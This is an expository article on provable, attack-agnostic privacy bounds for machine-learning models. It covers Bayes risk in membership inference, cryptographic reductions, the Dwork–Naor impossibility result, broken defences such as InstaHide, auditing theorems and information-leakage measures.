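# Security bounds that hold against every attack, and why they are hard to prove for learned systems

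## What does a guarantee against every attack say?

An attack-agnostic bound is a proved limit on how much any adversary can learn from a system, whatever method they use. Such bounds come from cryptography, from the statistics of confidential databases and, more recently, from the study of machine-learning models that companies and hospitals train on records about people. Anyone who can query or download such a model may try to work out whose records it was trained on and what those records contained. Researchers have published many such attacks, but a hospital that releases a model cannot list in advance the methods that someone will try on it five years later. A bound is meant to cover those methods too.

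*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019), a paper on measuring how much systems reveal, describes a set-up that fits most of the field. A *secret* takes one of several values with given probabilities. The system turns the secret into an *observation*, usually with some randomness, so the same secret can lead to different observations. An *adversary* is any rule that assigns a guess to each observation, whether a simple threshold, a second neural network or a person's intuition. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) defines an attack on a trained model just as broadly, as any measurable map from the model's parameters and a candidate record to a yes or a no ("measurable" is a technical condition that excludes nothing one could run on a computer).

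An adversary who sees nothing can still guess, and does best by guessing the most probable secret. The success rate of that strategy is the *prior success*. *Leakage* is how much the adversary improves on it by observing the system.

### Training, membership and reconstruction

A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it records with known answers, measures its error with a function called the loss, and computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The training program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of records, often going through the same data many times. The finished parameters therefore depend on the training records and on any randomness in the procedure. The model tends to fit its training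 records somewhat better than new records of the same kind, and it is often more confident on them.

*Membership inference* exploits this difference. The adversary has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. If a clinic trained the model only on patients with a certain infection, learning that a patient's record was in the training set reveals that the patient had the infection. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that restates attacks on training data as games, describes the standard version. A challenger draws a training set at random from a population and tosses a fair coin. Depending on the coin, the challenger picks a test record from the training set or draws a fresh one from the population. The challenger then trains the model and gives it to the adversary with the test record, and the adversary guesses how the coin fell.

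*Reconstruction* is a more ambitious attack, in which the adversary tries to recover the content of a training record. A definition of success must specify how close the recovered record has to be to the original, and prior success depends on how many contents are plausible. For an adversary trying to extract a four-digit PIN from a language model, prior success is 1 in 10,000 if all PINs are equally likely, compared with 1 in 2 for membership inference when a fair coin decides membership.

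### A limit of 70%

Take a record that is in the training set with probability 1/2. The adversary submits it to the model and sees only whether the model reports high or low confidence. For members the model reports high confidence with probability 0.8, for non-members with probability 0.4. Multiplying these figures by 1/2 gives the probability of each combination:

| | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
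| High confidence | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Low confidence | 0.10 | 0.30 |

For each row, the adversary must choose one column, and wins with the probability in that cell. The best choices are "member" in the upper row, with probability 0.40, and "non-member" in the lower row, with probability 0.30, for a total success rate of 70%. There are only three other fixed rules. Always answering "member" succeeds half the time, as does always answering "non-member", and reversing the best rule succeeds 30% of the time. An adversary who chooses among the four rules at random gets an average of their success rates, which cannot exceed the highest of them. So no adversary can do better than 70%, no matter how the adversary found the rule or how much computing power that took.

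The remaining 30% is the *Bayes risk*, the smallest error rate that any adversary can reach when guessing the secret from the observation. With π(s) for the prior probability of secret s and P(o | s) for the probability that this secret produces observation o, Cherubin and colleagues' formula reads

R* = 1 − Σₒ maxₛ P(o | s) π(s).

Adding the largest cell in each row of the table and subtracting the total from 1 gives 1 − (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.30. The model therefore raises the adversary's chance of success from the prior 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 percentage points.

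The 70% figure assumes a prior of 1/2 and changes with the prior. Suppose that only one candidate record in ten is a member. The probability that a record is a member and gets high confidence is then 0.08, and the probability that it is a non-member and gets high confidence is 0.36, so "non-member" is the better answer even after a high reading. The best adversary ignores the model, always answers "non-member", and is right 90% of the time. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) uses the same prior to show why raw accuracy misleads, because such an attack looks impressive but has learned nothing. Salem and colleagues therefore prefer to report the adversary's advantage over the baseline, one of several measures of leakage. The model still leaks some information in this example, because a high reading raises the probability of membership from 10% to about 18%. That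 increase is too small to change a single best guess but may matter to someone with other evidence.

If a researcher attacks this model and is right 62% of the time, that one attack proves that some adversary can reach 62%. The claim that no adversary exceeds 70% covers every possible attack, so no number of individual attacks can prove it. Aubinais and colleagues build this second kind of claim into their definition of security, which depends on the highest accuracy among all possible attacks.

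Together, the two results show that the best adversary achieves between 62% and 70%. In this case the figure is exactly 70%, because the simple rule of answering "member" when confidence is high reaches the upper limit. A bound is *tight* when it is close to the true value, as this one is. If the proof had used cruder steps and arrived at 95%, the bound would be correct but *loose*. A bound of 100% would be *vacuous*, meaning it would exclude nothing.

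Proofs about large neural networks often give nearly vacuous bounds, and the bound alone doesn't show why. The proof may be loose, or it may assume a stronger adversary than anyone will meet in practice. The theorem may depend on a quantity that nobody can measure or compute for a real network, so the proof has to use a crude substitute. Or the model may in fact leak as much as the bound allows.

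### Every attack within the threat model

A guarantee against "every attack" covers only the attacks allowed by a threat model, which specifies what the adversary sees, what it knows beforehand, what it can compute, and what counts as success. The bound depends on each of these.

In the example, the adversary sees only one word, "high" or "low". Many commercial services allow only queries (black-box access), but a company that ships its model inside a phone app gives a malicious customer all the parameters (white-box access), and the table for that customer would have to be much larger. Even a little more information can raise the adversary's success rate above the 70% limit. If the developer releases a second model, trained afresh on the same records, and the two confidence readings for a given record vary independently, the best rule is to answer "member" only when both readings are high.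 This rule succeeds in 74% of cases. The proof of the 70% limit is still correct, but it applies to an adversary who has one reading.

The adversary knows the prior and the two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.4, beforehand. In definitions for machine learning, the adversary usually also knows the training algorithm and the distribution the records came from. In one common definition of reconstruction, the adversary even knows every training record except the target. Few real attackers know this much, but definitions assume it because a limit that holds against a well-informed adversary also holds against one who knows less. The limit may therefore be far above what real attackers achieve.

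Salem and colleagues found that most definitions in the machine-learning literature don't limit the adversary's computing power. A bound of this type still holds as computers get faster. Definitions also differ in what counts as success. The 70% is an average over records, and Salem and colleagues point out that an attack with roughly 50% accuracy across a population may still do well against particular people. If the definition lets the adversary choose the record, the bound protects unusual people too, which makes it harder to prove.

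A theorem gives no protection against attacks outside its threat model, as cryptographers have repeatedly found. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, collected such failures over fifteen years. Some came from adversaries who saw more than the definition allowed for, such as how long a device took to reject a faulty message. For Bluetooth, the theorem was about a slightly different system from the one in use. Lindell published a security proof in 2009 for the step in which two devices agree on a key. In 2018 Biham and Neumann broke that step with a simple attack that gave the intruder the key about a quarter of the time. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, given by two coordinates, and the owner compares a six-digit value on the two screens. Lindell's version computed this value from both coordinates of each point, but the real protocol used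 only the first, so an intruder could tamper with the second without anyone noticing.

The same caution applies to commercial promises. When NIST, the US standards agency, presented its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, it gave the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible. A reader cannot tell what such a vendor has promised unless the guarantee specifies the four parts of a threat model.

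### How cryptography covers unknown attacks

Cryptographers have made claims about all adversaries for decades, usually by using a *reduction*, a method for converting any successful attack into a solution of a mathematical problem believed to be hard. *Intractable Problems in Cryptography* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2010) illustrates this with the simplest form of ElGamal encryption. The scheme works in a group, a set whose elements can be added and subtracted, with a public element P. Alice picks a secret number x and publishes Q = xP. To send her a message M, Bob picks a random number y and transmits R = yP and C = M + yQ. Alice knows x, so she can compute xR, which equals yQ, and subtract it from C to get M.

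An eavesdropper sees xP and yP. Finding xyP from these is the Diffie-Hellman problem, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in well-chosen groups. Suppose someone had a box that decrypts ElGamal messages without Alice's secret. Given xP, yP and a random element T in place of the masked message C, the box would return T − xyP. Subtracting this from T gives xyP, so the box's owner could solve the Diffie-Hellman problem. The argument doesn't depend on how the box works, so it also applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

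This is an efficient way to deal with unknown adversaries, but the result is conditional. As Koblitz and Menezes note, an unconditional proof for a public-key scheme would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous open conjecture in computer science. A reduction can also be loose. If it turns a fast attack into a very slow solution of the hard problem, the guarantee may be meaningless at the key sizes people use. By contrast, the 70% limit rests on no unproved conjecture about hard problems, but stating it requires the probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, and there is no simple way to find their counterparts for a real network.

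A ciphertext should be readable to the recipient, who has a key, and indistinguishable from noise to everyone else, but a trained model has to work for whoever uses it, and the adversary may be one of the users. We therefore can't expect to prove that extracting anything about a model's training data is as hard as the Diffie-Hellman problem. Cryptography can keep the data hidden while several parties train a model together, so that none of them learns more than the finished model reveals. It cannot stop the finished model from revealing something, because a model that revealed nothing about its training data would behave the same way whatever the data had been, and nobody would have a reason to train it.

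### Why no useful release can prevent all inference

The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard in general. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average heights of women by nationality. An adversary who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her exact height only after the averages are published.

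The proof generalizes the parable. Suppose the secret is a single bit, whether a certain person has an illness, and the release lets readers work out another bit they could not have guessed, such as whether the number of patients in some town is odd. Someone who knows the database tells the adversary only whether the two bits are equal. This hint is useless without the release, because the second bit is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, but anyone who has read the release can use it to work out the diagnosis. For longer secrets, Dwork and Naor extract a string of nearly random bits, as long as the secret, from the unpredictable part of the release and combine it with the secret bit by bit. This is a one-time pad whose key is derived from the published statistics.

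Adding noise to the statistics does not prevent the attack as long as readers still get most of them approximately right, because the construction can correct the errors. Limiting the adversary's computing power does not prevent it either, because the attack takes little computation. Under technical conditions, mainly that the release contains enough information that could not have been predicted, the adversary succeeds with probability close to 1, while a person who has only the hint almost always fails.

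Dwork and Naor grant that their adversary, who is given such a hint, is "arguably contrived", and they do not conclude that the study of disclosure should stop. Their result limits what a definition can guarantee. A guarantee that covers every possible kind of background knowledge must cover contrived kinds too, and against the contrived kinds an absolute guarantee fails for any release that gives readers new information.

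In the parable, Terry Gross's height would be disclosed even if her record were not in the database, because it follows from a fact about Lithuanian women and a fact about her. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a medical example. Studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that Mr. S smokes can infer that his risk is raised. The researchers who established the link before he was born did not violate his privacy. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns about definitions that simply compare what an adversary believes before and after a release, since these count the discovery about smoking as a breach.

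Guarantees therefore limit only what the system adds to a baseline, so their meaning depends heavily on which baseline is used. In the membership game, the adversary receives the population's distribution at the start. Its prior success already reflects general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, so it can gain only by working out whether a particular record was in the training set. Differential privacy, the most widely used guarantee, uses the same system run without the person's record as its baseline. Dwork and Naor acknowledge that a bad disclosure can still happen under differential privacy. An insurer might consult the database and refuse to insure Terry Gross, but the chance of that would be almost the same if she had never taken part.

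## Why does a failed attack not show that nothing leaks?

Many methods for protecting training data have no proof of security. Their designers try the best attacks they know and, when those fail, present the methods as private. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) did this with *InstaHide*, a scheme that would let hospitals train a model together without showing one another their patients' images. They thought differential privacy would reduce accuracy too much and cryptographic methods would require too much computation, so they scrambled the images instead.

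To encode a private image, a hospital blends it with another private image and a few public ones, using random weights, then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. It makes these choices again for every encoding. Huang and colleagues had already broken blending alone. Blends that share an image resemble each other, so an attacker can find them and average them to recover that image. The sign flips stopped this attack, and the other known attacks also failed. Huang and colleagues also argued that an attacker would have to solve a hard computational problem, and they published a set of encoded images as a challenge.

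In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) solved the challenge, a set of 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, in under an hour. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which made the sign flips irrelevant. Then they trained a neural network, on examples they had made themselves, to recognize whether two encodings shared a private image. The network was right 91% of the time, which was enough to sort the encodings into 100 groups. The encodings in a group share one private image, but the other images mixed into them vary, so they searched for the private images that best fit the encodings and treated the public images as noise. They recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images.

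Blending more images into each encoding made the attack work better, because a sum of many unrelated images behaves more like the random noise that the attack assumes. Huang and colleagues had expected more blending to make the scheme safer, and they later added a note that their security analysis might need revision.

Carlini and colleagues also proved that no encoding can meet a stricter standard. Whenever a learner can get useful accuracy from encoded data on a nontrivial task, some adversary can guess better than chance which of two datasets the encoder used, even if the two differ in a single record. The adversary's advantage is only about 1/n for a dataset of n records, so the theorem doesn't imply that anyone can recover pictures. Recovering them took a separate attack, which nobody had thought of when InstaHide passed its tests.

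### Averages that hide the most exposed records

Defences against membership inference have also looked stronger than they were. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) re-examined defences that had seemed to reduce attacks to little better than random guessing. The earlier evaluations had severely underestimated the risk, partly because they reported only averages over all records. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found the same problems in five more defences, which they tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

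Aerni and colleagues' main attack requires the adversary to train many models, some with the target record and some without. The adversary then checks which group's confidence on that record is closer to the released model's. They measured success as the share of members (records in the training data) that the attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most one in a thousand non-members. Against models with no defence, the attack identified about 4% of members. They then used 20,000 models to work out the rate for each record, and the rate for the most exposed record was 99.9%.

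An average over many records can hide a leak about one person. As an extreme case, suppose a system publishes only whether one particular woman is in the dataset. She has no privacy, but an adversary who attacks all 50,000 records gains an advantage only on hers. The adversary's average advantage is therefore tiny, which makes the system look private, and adding more records would shrink it further.

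Few researchers can train 20,000 models for each defence. Aerni and colleagues therefore planted 500 canaries, records chosen to be about as exposed as the worst natural ones, and measured the attack on those alone. Audits of DP-SGD and planted-secret tests of language models use the same device. Different defences needed different canaries:

| Defence | How it tries to hide members | Canaries | Share identified |
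|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Replaces the model's confidence figures with random ones in the same order | Mislabelled images | Roughly 30–70% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the loss on training records above a set level | Mislabelled images | Roughly 30–70% |
| SELENA | Trains the final model on the predictions of earlier models that had not seen the record | Mislabelled images with a duplicate in the data | 52.7% |
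| DFKD | Trains the final model on synthetic images only | Mislabelled images | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns features from unlabelled images, then adds a simple classifier | Images from another collection | Up to 65%, with access to the parameters |

DFKD looked like one of the most private of the five when Aerni and colleagues averaged over all records, but it was the second worst on canaries. Earlier researchers had argued that it was private because the synthetic images look nothing like the training data.

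SELENA even came with a proof that the final model's training on a record reveals nothing about that record's membership. The proof did not cover the effect of one record on another. If the training set contains a mislabelled photograph and a near-copy of it, the earlier models that learned the wrong label pass it on to the final model through their predictions on the copy. The attack's success rate was 13.8% for mislabelled images without a copy and 52.7% for those with one. SELENA's designers had conjectured that such pairs were unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

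These figures are only lower limits. Aerni and colleagues do not claim that their attacks are the best possible, and for DFKD they tried and failed to design a stronger one. They also tested models trained with DP-SGD, a method that clips each record's gradient and adds random noise. They used so little noise that the formal guarantee was vacuous, but the heuristic defences of similar accuracy still exposed at least 5.5 times as many canaries as the more accurate of these models. The experiment doesn't show why the attacks extracted so little despite the vacuous guarantee. The proof may be loose, or a better attack may exist.

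### When one failure limits every adversary

A failed attack should still be some evidence against leakage. If an auditor trains a large neural network on plenty of examples to tell members from non-members, and it fails, we would not expect another adversary to do much better. Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries*.

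In their set-up, the secret S is +1 for a member and −1 for a non-member, and T is the model's output for the record, such as its confidence. The auditor has the outputs for n records of known membership and uses them to look for the two-layer neural network, with k hidden neurons, that best predicts S from T. The network's loss is the average squared difference between its prediction and S. If half the records are members, a network that always predicts 0 has a loss of 1, so a loss near 1 means the attack has failed.

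The proof begins with the best possible adversary. For squared error this is a definite function, η(t), the average value of S among all records with output t. Barron proved in 1993 that a two-layer network with k neurons can approximate a smooth function with an error that shrinks as 1/√k. Some network of the auditor's size therefore does almost as well as η. Its loss on the n examples is also close to its loss on the whole population, with a discrepancy that shrinks as 1/√n. The auditor has chosen the network with the lowest loss on the examples, so the auditor's loss can't be higher than this network's. If even the auditor's loss is high, the loss of the best adversary must be high as well. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ,

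auditor's loss − lowest possible loss ≤ C₀√(log(1/δ)/2n) + C₁/k + C₂/√k.

Diaz and colleagues' limits on C₀, C₁ and C₂ all grow with the *Barron constant* of η. This constant is the sum of the strengths of the waves that make up η, each multiplied by the wave's frequency. It is small for a function that rises gently and large for one that jumps up and down many times, so the second kind may need far more neurons.

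Diaz and colleagues worked out one case completely. The output follows a bell curve centred at μ for one value of the secret and at −μ for the other, cut off at −3 and 3. The best adversary is η(t) = tanh(μt), and its Barron constant is μ. They used 1,000 neurons, 100,000 examples, a confidence level of 99% and values of μ between 0.01 and 0.1. Under the theorem, every adversary's loss had a lower bound of between 89% and 97% of the loss the auditor had measured, so the auditor's failure did rule out any large success.

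The guarantee depends heavily on η having a small Barron constant. If the constant were 10 instead of 0.1 and everything else stayed the same, the limit on the last term of the formula would be about 7.6, whereas a blind guess has a loss of 1. The auditor would need about 10 million neurons and 30 billion examples to recover the original precision.

Nobody knows the Barron constant for an arbitrary deep network. It is a property of η, which depends on how the model's outputs are distributed among members and among non-members. No formula describes these distributions for a deep network, and estimating them from samples is the problem the auditor started with. In the bell-curve example there is a formula for η, but anyone who has it can calculate the lowest possible loss without an audit. Diaz and colleagues point out that adding a little noise to the output satisfies their technical conditions.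 But if the noise is small, η can still fluctuate rapidly and have an enormous Barron constant.

The theorem is more practical for a model that can give only a few answers. The best adversary is then a short table of numbers, and the bound no longer depends on the Barron constant. With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the auditor's loss is at most about 0.02 above the lowest possible loss. An auditor could therefore use samples to certify a model that answers only "high" or "low", like the one in the previous section.

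Such a certificate covers every rule that an adversary might apply to T, but only if the adversary sees nothing except T. Aerni and colleagues got around HAMP's random confidence figures by ignoring them. They tested the model on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image and noted which ones it classified correctly, which gives one of 262,144 possible patterns instead of a single answer. They then compared the pattern with those from models trained with and without that image, so they used the record as well as the output. To cover adversaries like this, the auditor would have to include all of this in T. If few values of T then occurred twice in the sample, the auditor could fit the sample perfectly by memorising it, so the auditor's loss would fall towards 0 and the guarantee would become vacuous.

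### Estimating the error of the best adversary

An auditor can use a method that keeps improving as examples accumulate, instead of fixing the size of a network in advance. A learning rule is *universally consistent* if its error approaches the Bayes risk as the number of examples grows, whatever the system. Cherubin and colleagues showed that any such rule can be used to estimate the Bayes risk, and compared several.

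With the simplest rule, the auditor runs the system many times, counts how often each secret leads to each output, and guesses the most frequent secret for the output observed. If that output has not occurred before, counting leaves the auditor with only the prior to guess from. The nearest-neighbour rule does better on new outputs because the auditor guesses the secret that produced the closest output seen so far.

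Cherubin and colleagues tested both rules on artificial systems whose Bayes risk they could calculate. One system had 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, and it disguised each secret by adding random noise, with small shifts more likely than large ones. Counting needed 35,016 examples to come within the chosen tolerance of the Bayes risk, while nearest neighbour needed 333. But this advantage depends on the system. In a noisier version with a Bayes risk of 36%, both rules needed about 153,000 examples.

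Spiky, a system built to defeat the nearest-neighbour rule, has two secrets and 10,000 outputs arranged in a circle. One secret produces only even numbers and the other only odd numbers, so the output always reveals the secret and the Bayes risk is zero. But the closest neighbours of every output belong to the other secret. Nearest neighbour needed 29,863 examples, compared with 22,908 for counting. A variant that takes a vote among several neighbours needed more than 60,000, and for some sample sizes it did worse than random guessing.

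After 1,000 examples from Spiky, an auditor who relied on counting would expect an error of about 45%, almost that of a coin toss, although the system leaks the secret completely. A rule trained on a finite sample is itself an attack, so its true error can't be lower than the Bayes risk, and an auditor who stops too early will tend to underestimate the leakage. Cherubin and colleagues knew the Bayes risk in these experiments and could see when an estimate had reached it, but an auditor of a real system doesn't know it. For systems with continuous outputs, no method can provide a confidence interval without further assumptions.

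Tests on European passports show how uncertain such verdicts can be. The chips in some passports took a different time to answer a replayed message if it had originally been meant for them, which allowed someone to track the holder. Researchers proposed padding the response times and tested the result with a statistical tool, which found no evidence of leakage in two of the four sets of measurements. On those two sets, Cherubin and colleagues obtained attacks with accuracies of 51% and 54%, against 50% for guessing, and concluded that the padding still leaked. But there were only about 1,000 examples, of which they used a quarter for testing, so results this close to 50% could be due to chance, and the sample is too small to show whether the padded passports leaked.

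### Does "No Free Lunch" make estimation hopeless?

Cherubin and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem (Wolpert, 1996) to explain why there is no guarantee on finite samples. By this theorem, any two learning rules have the same error on outputs missing from their training examples when that error is averaged uniformly over all possible systems. This is true even if one of the rules is random guessing. So for any two estimators, the first converges faster on some systems and the second on others. Cherubin and colleagues recommend running several estimators and choosing the one that converges fastest.

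The uniform average is a weak reason for pessimism about real systems. If each of 10,000 outputs belongs to one of two secrets, there are 2^10,000 ways to assign them. In nearly all of these, knowing the secret behind one output doesn't help predict the secret behind the next. Real systems are usually more regular. Response times, power consumption and noisy location data tend to change gradually, so similar outputs often come from the same secret. That is why 333 examples were enough in the first system. Cherubin and colleagues themselves call Spiky contrived.

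A guarantee, however, has to hold for the system at hand, and it fails if even one irregular system could have produced the same sample. Irregular systems are also more likely in security than elsewhere, because designers of defences often remove the regularity that known attacks use. InstaHide's sign flips destroyed the resemblance between blends that shared an image, and HAMP's random figures destroyed the link between confidence and membership. Another regularity survived in each defence, in the absolute values of the pixels for InstaHide and in the predicted labels for HAMP, but attackers had to find it. An auditor who measures closeness in the wrong way could run a universally consistent rule on such a defence for a very long time without detecting the leak.

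### A limit from the nearest neighbour

The nearest-neighbour error can still bound every adversary's error if the sample is large enough. Suppose an output comes from one secret with probability p and from the other with probability 1 − p. The best adversary guesses the more likely secret and is wrong with the smaller of the two probabilities. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is so close to the output that its secret is effectively a second draw with the same probabilities. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong when the two draws differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.2, the best adversary is wrong 20% of the time and the nearest-neighbour rule 32% of the time.

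Cover and Hart showed in 1967 how to reason backwards from the second figure to the first. For two secrets, their result gives

R* ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − 2R_NN)),

where R* is the Bayes risk and R_NN the nearest-neighbour error in the limit of infinite data. An error of 32% gives ½(1 − √0.36) = 0.20. No adversary who sees the same outputs can then be right more than 80% of the time, while the nearest-neighbour attack itself is right 68% of the time. As Cherubin and colleagues recount, Cherubin used this limit in 2017 to measure defences against website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper tries to work out from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting.

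Unlike the theorem of Diaz and colleagues, this limit needs no Barron constant, but it holds only for an infinite sample. With finite data, the measured error may be far above its final value, and the formula then overstates how secure the system is. After 1,000 examples from Spiky, the nearest-neighbour error is still close to 50%. An auditor who put that into the formula would get a Bayes risk not far below 50%, when the true value is zero.

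### Why samples cannot certify mutual information

Many published bounds limit *mutual information*, the average amount that an observation reveals about a secret, measured in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a lower bound on this quantity estimated from N samples cannot grow faster than the logarithm of N if it must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution.

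Suppose the secret is one of M equally likely values and the observation always reveals it, so the mutual information is ln M nats. If the auditor draws N secrets and sees no repeats, M is probably much larger than N. But the sample would look the same whether M was N³ or N¹⁰⁰, so the auditor can't certify the larger figure. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the result in a form that gives concrete numbers. With a million samples, a valid lower limit on the mutual information will almost never exceed ln 1,000,000 nats, or about 20 bits. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes up 24,576 bits before compression, so a model could leak far more than this method could certify.

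McAllester and Stratos's theorem is about proving that a lot leaks. An auditor who wants to prove that little leaks needs an upper limit on the leakage, which samples alone can't supply either. Imagine a system that returns a blank page except in one run out of a million, when it prints the secret. An auditor who runs it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing only blanks, in which case they can't distinguish it from a system that always returns a blank and leaks nothing. If the secret consists of b random bits, the mutual information is b/1,000,000 bits, which exceeds any limit the auditor names once the secret is long enough. To rule out such a system, the auditor has to know something about how it produces its outputs, for example that the designer added random noise of a known size.

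## How can one number limit every attack?

A designer who knows how a system produces its outputs can limit how much any attack reveals about a secret, without trying any attacks. The argument uses the *data-processing inequality*, the rule that nothing computed from an observation can contain more information about the secret than the observation does.

Suppose an adversary runs a program on the observation. The program may be a simple threshold or a neural network that took a year to train, and it may use random numbers. Anyone who has the observation could run the same program, so the result adds no information about the secret beyond what the observation already contains. The result alone therefore can't contain more information about the secret than the observation does.

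An attack is a program that takes an observation and outputs a guess at the secret. A limit on how much the observation reveals about the secret therefore limits how well any attack can guess it. This limit depends only on the prior probability π(s) of each secret s and the probability P(o | s) that s produces observation o.

The rule's one condition is that the program has no other source of information about the secret. For example, the attackers who defeated HAMP saw 18 answers, so a limit for one answer did not apply to them. The rule also covers processing by the developer. An online service computes its answers from the model's parameters, so a limit for someone who has the parameters also applies to customers who can only send queries.

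*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) recounts a converse. If one system never leaks more than another, whatever the prior and whatever the adversary wants, the first is equivalent to the second followed by some processing. So if a developer changes a system in a way that isn't equivalent to processing its output, some adversary learns more from the new system than from the old one.

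### How much better does the guess become?

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring leakage by the success of an adversary who has one guess. *Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the factor by which the observation raises that success:

log₂ [ Σₒ maxₛ P(o | s) π(s) / maxₛ π(s) ].

Leakage is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the best adversary's success rate, which is 1 minus the Bayes risk, and the denominator is the success rate from guessing with the prior alone. The model in the first section reports high confidence with probability 0.8 for members and 0.4 for non-members. With a prior of 1/2, its output raises the best success rate from 50% to 70%, a factor of 1.4, so the leakage is log₂ 1.4, or about 0.49 bits. Allowing m guesses instead of one raises the success rate by at most a factor of m, so restricting the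 adversary to one guess is less severe than it looks.

The result depends on the prior. With one member in ten, the best adversary ignores the model, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

An adversary may also want something other than the exact secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced *g-leakage* for this purpose. A gain function g(w, s) gives the value, from 0 to 1, of making guess w when the secret is s. It can reward a near miss, a correct part of the secret, or success within three tries. The leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the expected gain rises:

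log₂ [ Σₒ max_w Σₛ π(s) P(o | s) g(w, s) / max_w Σₛ π(s) g(w, s) ].

If only the exact secret has any value, this is min-entropy leakage again.

A designer rarely knows the adversary's prior, and still less what the adversary wants. *Maximal leakage* removes both from the formula. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, consider an adversary who wants to guess some fact U that affects the observation only through the secret. U could be a password, when the secret is the timing of someone's keystrokes. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can improve the guess, over all possible facts U, and prove that it equals

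log₂ Σₒ maxₛ P(o | s),

where the maximum runs over the secrets that can occur at all. The prior has no other influence. In the example, the larger probability is 0.8 for a high reading and 0.6 for a low one. Their sum is 1.4, so the maximal leakage is also 0.49 bits, and multiplying the prior success of 50% by 1.4 gives the exact limit of 70%.

A short proof shows that no adversary can exceed this factor, whatever the gain function. If the adversary guesses w after observing o, that observation contributes Σₛ π(s) P(o | s) g(w, s) to the expected gain. Replacing every P(o | s) with the largest of them cannot lower this sum. The sum then equals that largest probability times the expected gain from guessing w without any observation, which is at most the best prior gain. The largest probabilities for all the observations add up to 1.4, so the total expected gain is at most 1.4 times the best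 prior gain.

Some adversary also reaches the factor when one person in ten is a member, the prior for which min-entropy leakage was zero. Suppose the adversary wants to know which of ten equally large clinics a person attends. All members come from one clinic, the non-members are spread evenly over the other nine, and the clinic affects the model's confidence only through membership. Without the model, any guess is right 10% of the time. With the model, the adversary can name the members' clinic after a high reading, which adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the probability of success, and one of the other nine after a low reading, which adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The total is 14%, or 1.4 times the prior success. Issa and colleagues use the same construction for the general case, splitting each likely secret into pieces as improbable as the least likely secret so that the prior no longer favours any answer.

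They also got the same formula when the adversary could choose which fact to guess after seeing the observation, make several guesses, or succeed with only an approximate answer.

This generality makes the limit loose for some questions. If one candidate in ten is a member, always guessing "not a member" is right 90% of the time. The limit is 1.4 times that, or 126%, which rules out nothing. Issa and colleagues also bound the difference between the two success rates at 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29 percentage points, for any fact and any prior.

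Maximal leakage also applies to facts about people who are not in the data. Alvim and colleagues showed in 2014 that a release can't reveal more about an outside secret than its maximal leakage allows, whatever correlations the adversary knows. This is compatible with Dwork and Naor's impossibility result. In the one-bit version of their attack, the release reveals one unpredictable bit, so its maximal leakage is 1 bit. That can double the adversary's chance of guessing the person's diagnosis, which is enough to raise it from 50% to 100%.

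The factor by which an adversary's chance of success increases can also mislead. Alvim and colleagues describe a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that publishes the password of one random user. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing one user's password, when the adversary can choose which user, rises from about 0.1% to 100%. Both chances increase by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the leakage is 10 bits in both cases. To judge the risk, a designer also needs to know the adversary's initial chance of success.

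### Two programs with similar mutual information

Before Smith's paper, researchers mostly measured leakage by mutual information, which has the formula

I = Σₛ Σₒ π(s) P(o | s) log₂ [ P(o | s) / P(o) ],

where P(o) is the overall probability of observation o. Each term compares how often o occurs with secret s and how often it occurs in general. In the example with a prior of 1/2, high readings have an overall probability of 0.6 and low readings 0.4, and the four terms add up to about 0.125 bits.

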